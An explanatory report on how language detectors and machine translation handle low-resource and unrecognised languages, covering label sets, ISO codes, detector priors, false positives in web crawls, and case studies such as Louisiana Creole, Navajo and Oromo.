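# How language detection and machine translation handle low-resource and unrecognised languages, and what this means for their speakers

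## What makes a language low-resource or unrecognised

Language detection, which researchers call language identification (LID), automatically guesses which language a text or recording is in. Machine translation automatically converts text or speech from one language into another. Search engines, social networks and translation apps combine the two, and for widely used languages this works well enough that most people never think about it. But people use some 7,000 languages, and *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commercial products reliably identify only a few hundred of them in writing.

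A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for a program to learn from, however many people speak it. An unrecognised language is missing from a detector's label set, the fixed list of languages the program can identify. Text in that language therefore always gets another language's label or no label. "Unrecognised" here refers to software, so a language can have official status and still be missing from every label set.

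### From a guess to a translation

Most translation products follow the same steps. A detector predicts the language of the text. The program then translates it, using either a model for that language or a shared model that takes the language as an input. A person or another program then acts on the translation. For example, a reader replies, a filter hides a post, or an official files a form.

Louisiana Creole shows how errors in language detection lead to bad translations. A few thousand people speak this critically endangered language, and learners and speakers meet in groups on Facebook, Discord and other platforms. Dent and colleagues report that when a platform's automatic translation is on, the software frequently mistakes their posts for French, which causes misunderstandings. To demonstrate the problem without copying private posts, they entered their own sentence into Google Translate: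 *Mo sòr fé ègzemp-çila pou montré kofè li marsh pa*, meaning "I just made this example to show why it does not work". Google Translate labelled it Bambara, a language of Mali, and returned "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa".

Google Translate does not support Louisiana Creole, so a bad translation was to be expected. Dent and colleagues were more interested in the menu next to it, where a user who notices a wrong language label can change it only to a supported language, such as Haitian Creole or French. Users can get a slightly closer translation that way or switch automatic translation off, but they cannot label the text as Louisiana Creole.

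### Five conditions that people confuse

People call low-resource and unrecognised languages "small" or "rare", but those words don't distinguish between five different conditions. A language may have few speakers, have little digital text, be missing from the labels a detector can assign, be missing from a product's list of supported languages, or lack official status or a code in the international standard that computer systems use to name languages. A supported language is one that the product's maker says the product can handle, whatever the quality. These conditions often occur together, but none guarantees another.

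The number of people who speak a language does not determine whether translation software supports it. The last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974, but an island-wide revival has since produced thousands of new speakers, and Google Translate now supports the language (Caswell, 2024, *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*). Nigerian Pidgin, or Naija, has about 120 million speakers, according to *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, but it is not among the 135 entries on Microsoft's published list for its Translator service. A company can also support a language in one product and not in another. Google accepts Nigerian Pidgin in voice search and keyboard dictation, but Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, did not find it among the languages that Google Translate accepts by voice.

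Nigerian Pidgin also has little written text, because until recently people mainly spoke it. The BBC publishes pidgin news online every day, but in West African Pidgin English, for readers in Cameroon and Ghana as well as Nigeria. The same study compared the two varieties statistically and in translation experiments, and found that their word order and vocabulary differ too much for either to stand in for the other. A dataset that labels both "pidgin" therefore has less text in each than its total size suggests.

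Microsoft's list of supported languages has separate columns for detection and translation. Dogri, one of the scheduled languages in India's constitution, and Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, are marked as supported for translation but not for automatic detection. A person can translate Dogri text by selecting the language by hand, but a program that relies on automatic detection will never send that text to the Dogri model.

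Cherokee is an unusual case because it should be easy to detect. It has its own script, the syllabary that Sequoyah devised in the early nineteenth century, so a program could identify most Cherokee text from the characters alone. Some detectors already check the script first. Yet Microsoft's list omits Cherokee, though it includes Inuktitut and Yucatec Maya. Dent and colleagues cite earlier work that noted the absence of Native American languages from the labels of Google Translate and similar systems, and took this as a sign that detection was the bottleneck. They see a product decision instead, in which companies add a label when they are ready to offer translation, though nothing technical forces them to wait. Cherokee supports their reading better than most languages would, but detecting it without being able to translate it would still leave the reader without a translation.

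### Codes, and the line between a language and a dialect

Most datasets identify each language by a unique three-letter code from the ISO 639-3 standard, such as *lou* for Louisiana Creole or *chr* for Cherokee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in 2007 and later merged it into a single revised standard, ISO 639:2023. It is meant to cover every documented human language, whether living, extinct or constructed, and whether spoken, written or signed. It also includes the code *und* for text whose language cannot be determined.

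ISO 639 still adds new codes. *Records and registration forms for April 2026 ISO 639 changes* (Ewell, 2026) lists codes added on 15 April 2026 for Kurdish Sign Language and for Tugunese, a Portuguese-based creole also known as Batavian Portuguese Creole. Before then, a dataset organised by these codes had no category for either language. Having a code does not guarantee that any product will support a language, as the case of Louisiana Creole shows.

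ISO's *Codes for the representation of names of languages* (2007) acknowledges that no single definition of "language" suits everyone, and gives three working rules for deciding which varieties get their own code. Two related varieties normally count as one language if speakers of each understand the other without having to learn it. If they understand each other only marginally, the varieties can still count as one language when their speakers share a literature or an identity. Varieties whose speakers understand each other well can count as two languages if they have well-established separate identities.

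The first rule is less precise than it sounds. Understanding can be one-sided: Ethnologue's *Nailing Jello to the Wall* describes conversations in the United States in which the other person seemed to understand the writer, who could not understand the reply. Understanding can also fade along a chain of dialects, so that neighbours understand each other but people at the two ends do not. The other two rules are openly based on history and identity. *Scope of denotation for language identifiers*, a guide to the codes, explains that Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian have separate codes, and also a shared one for contexts in which the distinction is not visible.

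Whether a variety gets its own code can depend on the wording of the standard, even when the way people speak has not changed. In 2021 the registry received two requests to give Taiwanese a code separate from Min Nan Chinese (*nan*), one of which would have split Min Nan eleven ways. In a 2024 post, the registrar of the codes (Nordmoe, *The classification of [nan] Chinese (Min Nan)*) found too little scholarly evidence in either. No scholar seemed to argue that speakers of Taiwanese and of other Min Nan cannot understand each other, so the best case for a separate code rested on identity and literature. The 2007 standard treated a well-established identity as a strong indicator by itself, but the 2023 standard is stricter and asks for long-standing, separately named identities together with established norms and distinct literatures. One reader objected that *nan* is far too diverse to be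 an individual language.

Arabic is the most important case for software. ISO 639-3 has more than 30 codes for distinct varieties of Arabic, while the older two-letter and three-letter lists have one each, *ar* and *ara*. ISO 639-3 keeps the broad code because all these communities use Standard Arabic in business and media. Microsoft lists a single "Arabic", so a speaker of Moroccan Arabic will find the language apparently supported, with no indication of how well the product handles what people say and type in Morocco.

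The broad code also distorts the training data. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta's research laboratory that covers more than 1,600 languages, and acknowledges that some Arabic dialect text can be labelled with the general code *ara*. The dialect then appears to have less text than it does, and the general "Arabic" collection contains text that is not Standard Arabic.

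### How little text counts as little

Researchers often classify languages by how much parallel text they have, meaning sentences paired with their translations, which are the main training material for machine translation. No Language Left Behind, an earlier Meta project, used a single threshold of one million parallel documents, most of which are single sentences. Alastruey and colleagues kept that threshold and added three more.

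| Category | Parallel documents |
|---|---|
| High-resource | more than 50 million |
| Mid-resource | 1 million to 50 million |
| Low-resource | 40,000 to 1 million |
| Extremely low-resource | 1,000 to 40,000 |
| Zero-resource | fewer than 1,000 |

They placed the lines by plotting translation quality against the amount of parallel text. They had their own model translate Bible passages in 1,560 languages and scored the results with an automatic metric. Quality rose clearly past a million documents. It also changed at around 40,000, which is roughly the size of a Bible plus one more source. A "zero-resource" language may still have a few sentences in a volunteer-built collection, or plenty of untranslated text, which the categories do not count.

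Alastruey and colleagues themselves call the definition of a low-resource language "somewhat arbitrary", or at least highly dynamic, because anyone may create new data at any time. A single commissioned translation project can move a language up a category. The boundaries between categories also come from the results of one family of models tested on scripture, and a test on news or chat might put them elsewhere.

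Some languages are exceptions and translate as well with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents as others do with far more. After inspecting these languages by hand, the researchers suggested that each closely resembles a high-resource language and that the model transfers what it learned from that language. Caswell gives similar examples from Google, where a large language model helped Google Translate learn languages close to Hindi, such as Awadhi and Marwadi, and French creoles, such as Seychellois Creole and Mauritian Creole. A small creole with a large relative can therefore be better placed for machine translation than a language with more speakers but no close relatives online.

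More rarely, a language with over a million documents translates badly. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the documents are of very poor quality or cover a single narrow subject. They also mention rare scripts, which the model's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it) represents poorly.

### Why the text is missing

Schooling and migration account for part of the shortage of text. Many children learn to read and write only in an official language. Alastruey and colleagues describe how younger people then leave rural areas for cities and universities, and become fluent in the official language and often in English while their command of the older language weakens. Their grandparents know it best, while younger people, who are the most likely to write online, are often the least likely to write in it.

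Typing is also an obstacle. Techpoint Africa reported that Google offers keyboards for around 200 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Writers without a suitable font sometimes used one that showed the right letters on screen while the file stored the codes of different characters. People can read such a page, but software processes it as gibberish.

Many languages are mainly spoken, and even those that people write may have no agreed spelling. Caswell notes that many languages have no single standard form, so Google has to choose a variety. For Romani, which has dialects all over Europe, Google's models produce text closest to Southern Vlax, with elements of other dialects. Differences in spelling and dialect further divide the small amount of text available.

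Finally, much writing exists where researchers cannot collect it. Dent and colleagues note that speakers of languages long regarded as unwritten, from Luxembourgish to the Zapotec languages of Mexico, now write them on social media and in messaging services. Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, cannot reach private chats, and privacy law and platform contracts have narrowed researchers' access to the rest. Public datasets therefore rely on Wikipedia, news and the Bible. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make the translations easy to align, but its language is often old and formal.

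### Coverage

Ethnologue, the best-known catalogue of languages, lists 7,164 in use (*How many languages are there in the world?*). The total depends on what counts as living. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), which draws on Ethnologue, includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more but that a community still identifies with.

| | Languages |
|---|---|
| In use worldwide | about 7,000 |
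| Meta's Omnilingual MT, March 2026 (research system) | more than 1,600 as source, about 1,200 as target |
| Google Translate, April 2026 | almost 250 |
| Microsoft Translator | 135 entries |

The figures in these rows are not quite comparable. Alastruey and colleagues usually count each combination of language and script, so Mandarin counts twice, once in simplified characters and once in traditional. Microsoft likewise lists Serbian and Portuguese twice each. Meta's figure also includes many languages that the system translates only roughly.

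Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, writes that the service supports 95% of the world's population. It can do so while omitting more than 96% of languages because speakers are very unevenly distributed. According to Ethnologue, 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, while about 40% of languages are endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users each. The 200 largest languages cover about 88% of people. Each further batch adds fewer people. The 110 languages that Google added in 2024 had 614 million speakers in total, about 8% of the world's population.

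The number of people a translation tool supports depends on whether second languages count. Google Arts & Culture describes the 88% as native speakers of the top 200 languages, whereas Alastruey and colleagues, using Ethnologue's figures, describe it as people who speak one of them as a first or second language. Yao does not explain how Google arrived at 95%. If that figure includes second languages, a Louisiana Creole speaker who also knows English counts as supported by Google Translate. Taken at face value, the remaining 5% is about 400 million people, but the number whose first language is missing could be considerably larger.

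### Scores for detection and translation

A list of the languages a program covers doesn't show how well it handles each one. Researchers use four scores for detection, defined here with an invented example. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are in Dogri, and a detector labels 60 posts as Dogri, 40 of them correctly.

- **Precision** is the share of the posts labelled Dogri that deserve the label: 40 of 60, or 67%.
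- **Recall** is the share of the real Dogri posts that the detector finds: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of the other posts that wrongly get the Dogri label: 20 of 950, or about 2%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), on a scale from 0 to 100. Here it is 73.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that labelled all 1,000 posts Dogri would have perfect recall, 5% precision and an F1 of about 10. The false positive rate is easy to misread. In this example it is only 2%, yet a third of the posts labelled Dogri are in another language.

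Translation needs a different kind of score, because a sentence has many good translations. A common one is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short letter sequences a program's output shares with a human translation. If the human translator wrote "closed" and the program wrote "closes", the two words share 5 of 6 single letters, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples, 2 of 3 four-letter sequences, 1 of 2 five-letter sequences and 0 of 1 six-letter sequences. These fractions average 0.59, a chrF of 59. Because it counts partial matches, chrF suits languages that build long words out of many endings, whereas a method that compared whole words would score this output zero. But chrF is a poor guide to meaning, because a translation that leaves out the word "not" keeps almost all of its letter sequences and still scores high. Alastruey and colleagues note this weakness in a close variant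 of the score.

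## How a detector chooses a language, and what it does with one it does not know

Most text detectors identify a language by counting short sequences of letters. This usually works without a dictionary or grammar because languages differ so much in which sequences are common. For example, *the* and *ing* are common in English, and *prz* is common in Polish.

### From letters to a label

The documentation for Google's *Compact Language Detector v3 (CLD3)* uses the word "banana" to show how a detector counts letter sequences. The word contains four three-letter sequences, *ban*, *ana*, *nan* and *ana*, so *ana* has a share of two in four. A detector computes such shares for the whole text, often for several sequence lengths. It then uses them to score every language in its label set and returns the one with the highest score.

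Some detectors turn counts into scores using a separate statistical model of each language. *Compact Language Detector 2* (Sites, 2013) describes how CLD2, the predecessor of CLD3, does this. CLD2 lowercases the text, deletes digits and punctuation, and cuts the rest into sequences of four letters. It marks where words begin and end, so *look* as a complete word counts differently from the same letters at the start of *looking*. A table gives each sequence's probability in the three to six languages where it is most likely, and the program combines these probabilities as if each sequence were independent evidence. Another widely used detector, langid.py, also uses this method, which is known as naive Bayes.

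CLD2 identifies a language by script alone when no other language in the label set uses that script, as with Greek or Thai. Its 83 languages already included Cherokee in 2013.

CLD3 and fastText, a text classifier from Meta's research laboratory, are trained on all their languages together. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) describes how fastText works. Each letter sequence and each word has its own list of numbers. The program averages these lists over the text, and a final layer converts the average into one score per language. Training adjusts all the numbers at once so that the correct label scores higher than the others on the training texts. Two large research detectors, GlotLID and OpenLID, are fastText models trained on different collections. GlotLID has more than 2,000 labels and OpenLID has about 200.

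A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into percentages. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all languages. If a label set has only three languages, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, they receive about 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of −97, −99 and −100 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. A high percentage therefore means that the text fits one label much better than the others, but it may still fit all of them badly.

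A detector with a separate model for each language also takes in a new language more easily. It needs only one more model, whereas a model that learned all the languages together usually needs retraining. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes UniLID, a detector with separate models. UniLID estimates how often each language uses each of about 100,000 word pieces, then picks the language under which the text is most probable. In a test with 235 languages and only five training samples for each, it labelled 69% of texts correctly, against 10.5% for fastText. With 25 samples each, it reached 89%. The samples came from a clean Wikipedia collection, though, and real collections in small languages often contain web code and stray text in larger languages.

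### How the prior decides close cases

A detector's answer also depends on its priors. A prior is the probability that a detector gives a language before it examines the text. The usual rule is to choose the language with the largest value of

P(text given language) × P(language)

The first factor measures how well the text fits the language, and the second is the prior. Dent and colleagues illustrate the rule with English and an unnamed rare language. English has a prior of 0.40 and the rare language has a prior of one in a million, roughly what a count of texts worldwide would give. The text fits the rare language 100 times better than it fits English. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation for a bilingual chat group that uses both languages equally.

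| | English | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| P(text given language) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Worldwide prior | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Product | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 |
| Prior in the chat group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

With worldwide priors, the odds are 4,000 to 1 in favour of English. With the chat group's priors, they are 100 to 1 in favour of the rare language, even though the text and the two language models are the same.

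The worldwide priors favour English by 400,000 to 1, so the text would have to fit the rare language more than 400,000 times better than English to outweigh them. A longer text can do that. If one short message favours the rare language by 100 to 1, three equally strong messages together favour it by a million to 1. The prior therefore matters most for short texts, such as chat messages and comments.

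Few developers use raw worldwide frequencies. Many duplicate rare-language text in the training data or remove some of the common-language text, and Meister and colleagues give every language the same prior. On a general web crawl, equal priors cause the opposite problem. They treat every page as equally likely to be in a rare language or in English, so even a tiny error rate over billions of pages produces more false examples of the rare language than real ones.

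### Why an unrecognised language gets a wrong label

For an unrecognised language the prior is effectively zero. Any score multiplied by zero is still zero, so the detector cannot choose the right language however much text it is given. It returns the best match among the languages it can recognise.

When a detector has no label for a language but has one for a close relative, it usually chooses the relative. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that an earlier version of their detector labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. Serbs write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the detector had a Serbian label only for Cyrillic.

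A detector can assign almost any label to a text in a language unrelated to those in its label set, and the way fastText saves memory adds to the problem. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) explain in *GlotCC* that fastText assigns every letter sequence to one of a fixed number of slots, two million by default, without checking whether the sequence occurred in training. A sequence from an unfamiliar script shares a slot with sequences from known languages and counts as evidence for them. The detector can then confidently label text in a writing system that was absent from its training data.

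### Navajo and Comanche

*Is It Navajo?* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's language detector on sentences from a collection of 10,000 in Navajo, the most widely spoken Native American language. The detector had no label for Navajo at the time, and it misidentified every sentence, assigning them to twenty unrelated languages, including Icelandic, Lingala, Polish, Manx and Yoruba.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple classifier in which many decision trees vote on the label, using 153,832 sentences in Navajo and the twenty languages that Google's detector had suggested. It correctly labelled 97% of 38,458 test sentences, including 1,946 of the 1,975 in Navajo. It had the most trouble telling Czech, Slovak and Polish apart.

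The result shows that Navajo is easy to separate from those twenty languages once it has a label, but not that the classifier is better than Google's detector in general. The classifier had only 21 possible answers, while Google's detector had more than a hundred. The classifier's training and test sentences also came from the same collection.

Another test included four Apache languages, which are related to Navajo and had no labels of their own. The classifier labelled 91 of 107 Apache sentences as Navajo, ranging from 62% for Lipan Apache to 100% for Mescalero Apache (all 32 sentences). Yang and colleagues present this as a sign that the method generalises to the language family. For an Apache speaker, it is the same error that Google's detector made with Navajo, though the wrong answer is more plausible. A program could use the result to recognise the family, but only if it reported "Navajo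 or a related language" instead of "Navajo".

With a large language model, a user can also add a language by describing it in the prompt. Alvarez, Karajeanes and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies*, tried this with Comanche, which has fewer than 50 fluent speakers. They collected 412 Comanche phrases and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to identify the language. Without examples, it identified 56 of them correctly (13.5%). With one Comanche phrase and one English phrase in the prompt as examples, accuracy on a sample of 100 entries rose to 91%, and with three such pairs it reached 100%.

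One phrase could not have taught the model much Comanche. It probably helped mainly by making Comanche a likely answer, as a higher prior would. The test was also easy, since the only alternative in the examples was English. The experiment did not test whether the model could tell Comanche apart from Shoshone, a close relative it split from in the eighteenth century. Without examples, chatbots have done badly at identifying small languages in general. Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues in which ChatGPT's F1 was close to zero for more than half of 670 languages.

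### Ways of declining to answer

A detector can decline to label a text. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, which rejects a text if the best label's probability is too low. Fedorova and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. This helps only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. As the softmax example shows, a text that fits every label badly can still pass the threshold.

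Thresholds also reject good text. If a detector gives a sentence 45% for Bosnian, 35% for Serbian and 20% for Croatian, the sentence falls below the threshold even though it is almost certainly in one of the three. Speakers of languages with close relatives therefore lose more of their text than speakers of languages without them. Whether the threshold helps depends on the detector. Fedorova and colleagues got slightly better results from OpenLID-v3 with the threshold and from GlotLID without it.

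Kargaran and colleagues added 157 labels for "undetermined" text to the third version of GlotLID, following the ISO code *und*. These labels cover scripts, such as New Tai Lue, in which they had no reliable training text. For each label, they generated 100,000 lines of random characters from the script and trained the detector on them. They also added labels for material that is not language, such as image files opened as text and pages with broken character encoding.

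These labels stop the detector from giving a New Tai Lue page the name of an unrelated language. They don't help with an unrecognised language in Latin letters, because the detector has hundreds of Latin-script labels to choose from and no examples of "some other language in this script". Random letters would be a poor substitute for such examples, since real languages resemble each other far more than they resemble random strings.

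Another method is to run two detectors and keep only the texts on which they agree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and it produced the fewest false positives on their general test sets. On sentences from parliamentary debates, requiring agreement raised precision for Latin-script Serbian from 95% to 98% but lowered recall from 54% to 29%. On a set of Twitter users who wrote in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two detectors never agreed, so the combined system rejected everything.

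Developers can also merge labels that a detector confuses. OpenLID-v3 replaced the previous version's eight Arabic dialect labels with one. It also has a single label for Bambara and Dyula, two West African languages whose speakers understand each other. Kargaran and colleagues removed or merged every GlotLID label that scored below 70 on their validation data. A merged label is more often right, but anyone looking for text in one of the dialects can no longer find it by its label.

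Product designers decide whether users learn that a detector could not identify a language. CLD2 can return "unknown language", but it also has a setting that forces a best guess. Its documentation, as quoted on the Perl software catalogue MetaCPAN, recommends this setting for short text when an approximate answer is better than none. A forced guess may be reasonable for choosing a spelling dictionary, but it is riskier when a program uses it to translate a message for someone who cannot read the original.

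### Short, mixed and ambiguous texts

Even when a detector has a label for every language involved, some texts are hard to identify, most commonly short ones. Sites designed CLD2 for web pages of at least 200 characters, about two sentences, and warned that it would not do well on very short text. *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017) reports tests on strings of only 15 characters, in which the classifier identified the right language family 99.2% of the time and the right language 93.0% of the time. A few letters are often enough to identify a family, but they may not include the sequences that distinguish its languages.

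Mixed-language text is harder still. People who speak two languages often switch between them within a sentence, and a detector that divides 100% among its labels makes the two languages compete for a share. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) collected real mixed sentences in ten language pairs and checked whether a detector's two highest-ranked labels were the right two. The best result was 16%, by OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. On most pairs every detector scored close to zero, although they often found one of the two languages. CLD2 handles mixed text more directly by returning up to three languages with their approximate shares, and it can mark which stretch is in which language.

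Text in an unexpected script causes a different problem. GlotLID's labels combine a language with a script, so "rus-Cyrl" means Russian in Cyrillic letters. This lets a program rule out impossible combinations, but a combination missing from the list is in effect an unrecognised language. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters on their phones, and a detector trained only on the standard script has no suitable label for what they write. IndicLID covers 22 Indian languages in both their own scripts and Latin letters, but Dent and colleagues point out that such regional detectors depend on other software to send them the right texts. Meister and colleagues note that even leaving out accents in French or Vietnamese alters the letter sequences enough to cause a marked drop in accuracy.

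A text can be correct in more than one language. Fedorova and colleagues inspected samples of mislabelled parliamentary sentences in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and classed about a fifth as totally ambiguous, so any single label for those is partly arbitrary. Other errors were avoidable. Serbian usually has *mleko* for "milk" where Bosnian and Croatian have *mlijeko*, a difference a human reader would notice. Despite such spellings, the detectors often confused Serbian with Bosnian when the text also contained words found in both languages but not in Croatian. When a detector adds up many small pieces of evidence, they can outweigh the one a reader would find decisive.

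### Detecting spoken languages

Speech detectors also choose from a fixed list, but they have no script to help them. Everyday speech in Hindi and Urdu is largely the same, although the two are written in different scripts. Fernandes and Choudhary (2026), in *Anuvani-LID*, trained a detector on 54,643 hours of speech to identify India's 22 scheduled languages and Indian English. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has labels for only 15 of these 23. On one-second clips from one test set, the new detector's F1 was 76, against 52 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though Gemini had fewer languages to choose from.

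The detector still had trouble with Chhattisgarhi, a close relative of Hindi outside its label set. Given one clip in a known language and one in Chhattisgarhi, it was more confident about the known language in 84% of pairs, compared with 89% to 91% when the second clip was music or a non-Indian language. Confidence is therefore least useful for the languages that a detector is most likely to mislabel.

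Some researchers are moving away from a fixed list of languages. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026) describes the TidyLang Challenge, a contest in which one task uses 40 languages absent from training. The program receives sample recordings of a language and scores how closely a new clip resembles them. Each speaker in the contest's recordings uses between two and ten languages, so a program cannot succeed by recognising the speaker's voice. Adding a language this way requires sample recordings but no retraining.

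### Is low coverage self-imposed?

Dent and colleagues argue that detectors cover so few languages largely because of choices that researchers and companies have made. A language with a low prior, such as one text in a million, has almost no effect on a detector's overall accuracy, so developers can leave it out with no measurable loss. Developers usually describe the omission as a limit of the data or the model, but Dent and colleagues call it a strong modelling decision because it sets the language's probability to zero everywhere.

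They then argue that worldwide frequency is the wrong measure for most uses. Louisiana Creole is extremely rare on the web but common in the groups where people meet to write it. Mediterranean Lingua Franca, a contact language with mostly Romance vocabulary, is a historical example. An 1863 account of a French campaign in Senegal quotes Algerian soldiers speaking it, and one line combines French pronouns, Arabic animal names, Romance verbs and the name of a Senegalese town. This line would be very hard to identify for a detector choosing among all the world's languages. But a historian who knows that the text comes from France's African army mainly has to separate Lingua Franca from French and, to a lesser extent, Arabic.

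Information about a text's context is often available, but current systems discard it. CLD2 accepted hints such as the expected language, the web address's country ending and language tags in the page. CLD3 and fastText cannot easily use them, and Dent and colleagues warn that restricting such a model to a few candidate languages after training can make it unstable. Compilers of public tests deliberately hide the source and cut the text into short pieces, because knowing that a passage came from a Saint Lucian Bible, for example, would often make the answer obvious. The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) had already observed that general-purpose detectors ignore a text's source, although features specific to the source often help.

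Platforms may have a financial reason to leave languages out of their detectors. Once a platform shows that it can recognise a language, its users may reasonably expect it to moderate abuse and enforce its rules in that language too. That requires policy, annotation and legal work, which can cost far more than the detector and bring in little revenue. Universities have a different reason to neglect the problem, because leading conferences reward new methods over careful use of old ones.

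Dent and colleagues propose replacing the worldwide prior with a local one. A program would estimate which languages are plausible from the document's source, the user's interface language, earlier messages or what the user tells it. It could then exclude all other languages or give them a small probability. Detectors with a separate model for each language could do this without retraining. Dent and colleagues also want companies to disclose which languages their detectors exclude.

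They did not test the proposal and acknowledge that experiments would have made parts of their case more concrete. The Navajo and Comanche studies give the proposal some indirect support, because both languages became easy to identify once they were on a short list of plausible answers. However, both lists contained only unrelated languages.

Privacy is an obvious objection to using context, because the most informative context is often the most personal, such as where people live and which groups they belong to. Dent and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say that communities worried about surveillance need not have such a system. They suggest that coarse signals, such as the interface language, may be enough. But accurate detection carries risks however it works. Meister and colleagues warn that others could use it to suppress content from particular communities or to monitor them,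 and Fernandes and Choudhary advise against treating a detected language as evidence of ethnicity, religion or nationality.

Even with a local prior, a program needs text in a language to calculate how well a new text fits it. UniLID's results suggest that a few samples can be enough to tell languages apart, and Alvarez and colleagues gathered several hundred Comanche phrases from published sources. If a language has no agreed spelling, though, a few samples may reflect only the spelling of the people who wrote them.

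Context is least useful where related languages share a community. Some Louisiana Creole groups also welcome posts in Louisiana French, so knowing the group leaves both languages plausible, and the detector has to decide from the text. The same problem arises with Chhattisgarhi and Hindi in central India. Context can also be wrong, so Sites let CLD2's hints nudge the result but not force it. A program that allowed only English and Louisiana Creole in a group would mislabel a visitor's post in Haitian Creole.

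## Why accurate detectors still fill small-language collections with the wrong text

Developers of translation systems and language models take much of their text from the web. A crawler copies billions of pages, a program strips out menus and code, and a detector labels each page with a language. The pages labelled Oromo become the Oromo collection. Nobody can read them all, so the pages the detector mislabels end up in the training data. For a small language, the wrong pages can outnumber the right ones many times over, even when the detector scores above 95 on standard tests.

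### The effect of a language's share of the web

Suppose a crawl contains N pages, and a share x of them is in the language a developer wants. A detector with recall r finds xrN of those pages. If its false positive rate is f, it also gives the label to (1 − x)fN pages in other languages. Dividing the right pages by all the labelled pages gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

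*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language, and a detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%. The detector finds 9,900 of the target pages, but it also wrongly labels 0.01% of the other pages, about 10 million, as being in that language. About one page in a thousand in the resulting collection is in the right language.

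The same detector would look excellent on an ordinary test. With 1,000 sentences in each of 200 languages, it would find 990 of the sentences in the language and wrongly add about 20 of the other 199,000, for a precision of 98%. The detector is the same in both cases, but x has fallen from one in 200 to one in 10 million. Applied to languages of different sizes on the same web, it gives these results:

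| Pages in the language | Right pages labelled | Wrong pages labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 990,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| 100 million | 99 million | 10 million | 91% |
| 10 billion | 9.9 billion | 9 million | 99.9% |

Better recall hardly helps the smallest language, because it would add at most the 100 pages the detector still misses to a collection with 10 million wrong ones. The false positive rate has to fall, and for even half of the collection to be right, the detector could wrongly accept only about 9,900 of 100 billion pages, or one in ten million. For 90% to be right, it could wrongly accept only about one in 90 million.

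Ordinary test sets are too small to confirm rates like these. One part of FLORES+, a widely used set of translated sentences, has 1,012 sentences in each of about 225 language varieties, or some 228,000 sentences. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would have about an 80% chance of producing no false positives on them. On the crawl, it would still collect 100,000 wrong pages alongside the 9,900 right ones. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report false positive rates, ideally against major languages such as English, and have people read samples of the crawl. Some newer tests, such as *CommonLID* (2026), use web text that volunteers have labelled.

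### What the 2020 crawl collected

Caswell and colleagues trained detectors for up to 1,629 languages, with an average F1 above 90 on text held back from training. They then ran the detectors on a web crawl and asked fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, to judge samples of the output. For many of the smaller languages, only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language. The figure was 1% for Zhuang, a language of southern China, and 2% for Swiss German.

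Some of the errors came from the way these detectors add up evidence from letter sequences. Half of the Oromo collection was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, *essa*, *ess* and *sa* are among the most common letter sequences, so the repeated word outweighed the rest of the sentence. Text in which someone has held down a key or repeated a syllable many times has a similar effect, and it made up about half of the collection for Bodo in Bengali script.

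People also write with a space between letters, l i k e t h i s, which leaves the detector with single letters instead of sequences. For each major script, the detector tended to assign most of this text to one or two languages. Most of the Chechen collection was letter-spaced Russian, and most of the Lambadi collection was letter-spaced Telugu.

Other collections filled up with material that was not language. Garbled text from PDF files made up 91% of the collection for Varhadi, an Indian language, and web code made up 93% of the collection for Dimli, which is spoken in eastern Turkey. The web has billions of pages, so a detector that gives even a small share of one kind of junk a particular language's label can collect far more junk than real text.

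Having its own script can protect a language from most of these errors. In the collection for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, 99% of the text was right. But only 16% of the Cherokee collection was Cherokee, because some characters of the Cherokee syllabary resemble Latin letters and people use them to decorate English words.

Related languages caused two kinds of error. The detector had labels for Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Cyrillic but not in Arabic script, which some communities use. It labelled Kazakh and Kyrgyz pages in Arabic script as Uyghur, and they made up most of the Uyghur collection. Nigerian Pidgin and English each had a label, but they share so much vocabulary that a detector mistakes some English pages for Pidgin. English is so common online that these pages far outnumber the genuine Pidgin ones.

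### Word lists and a stronger model

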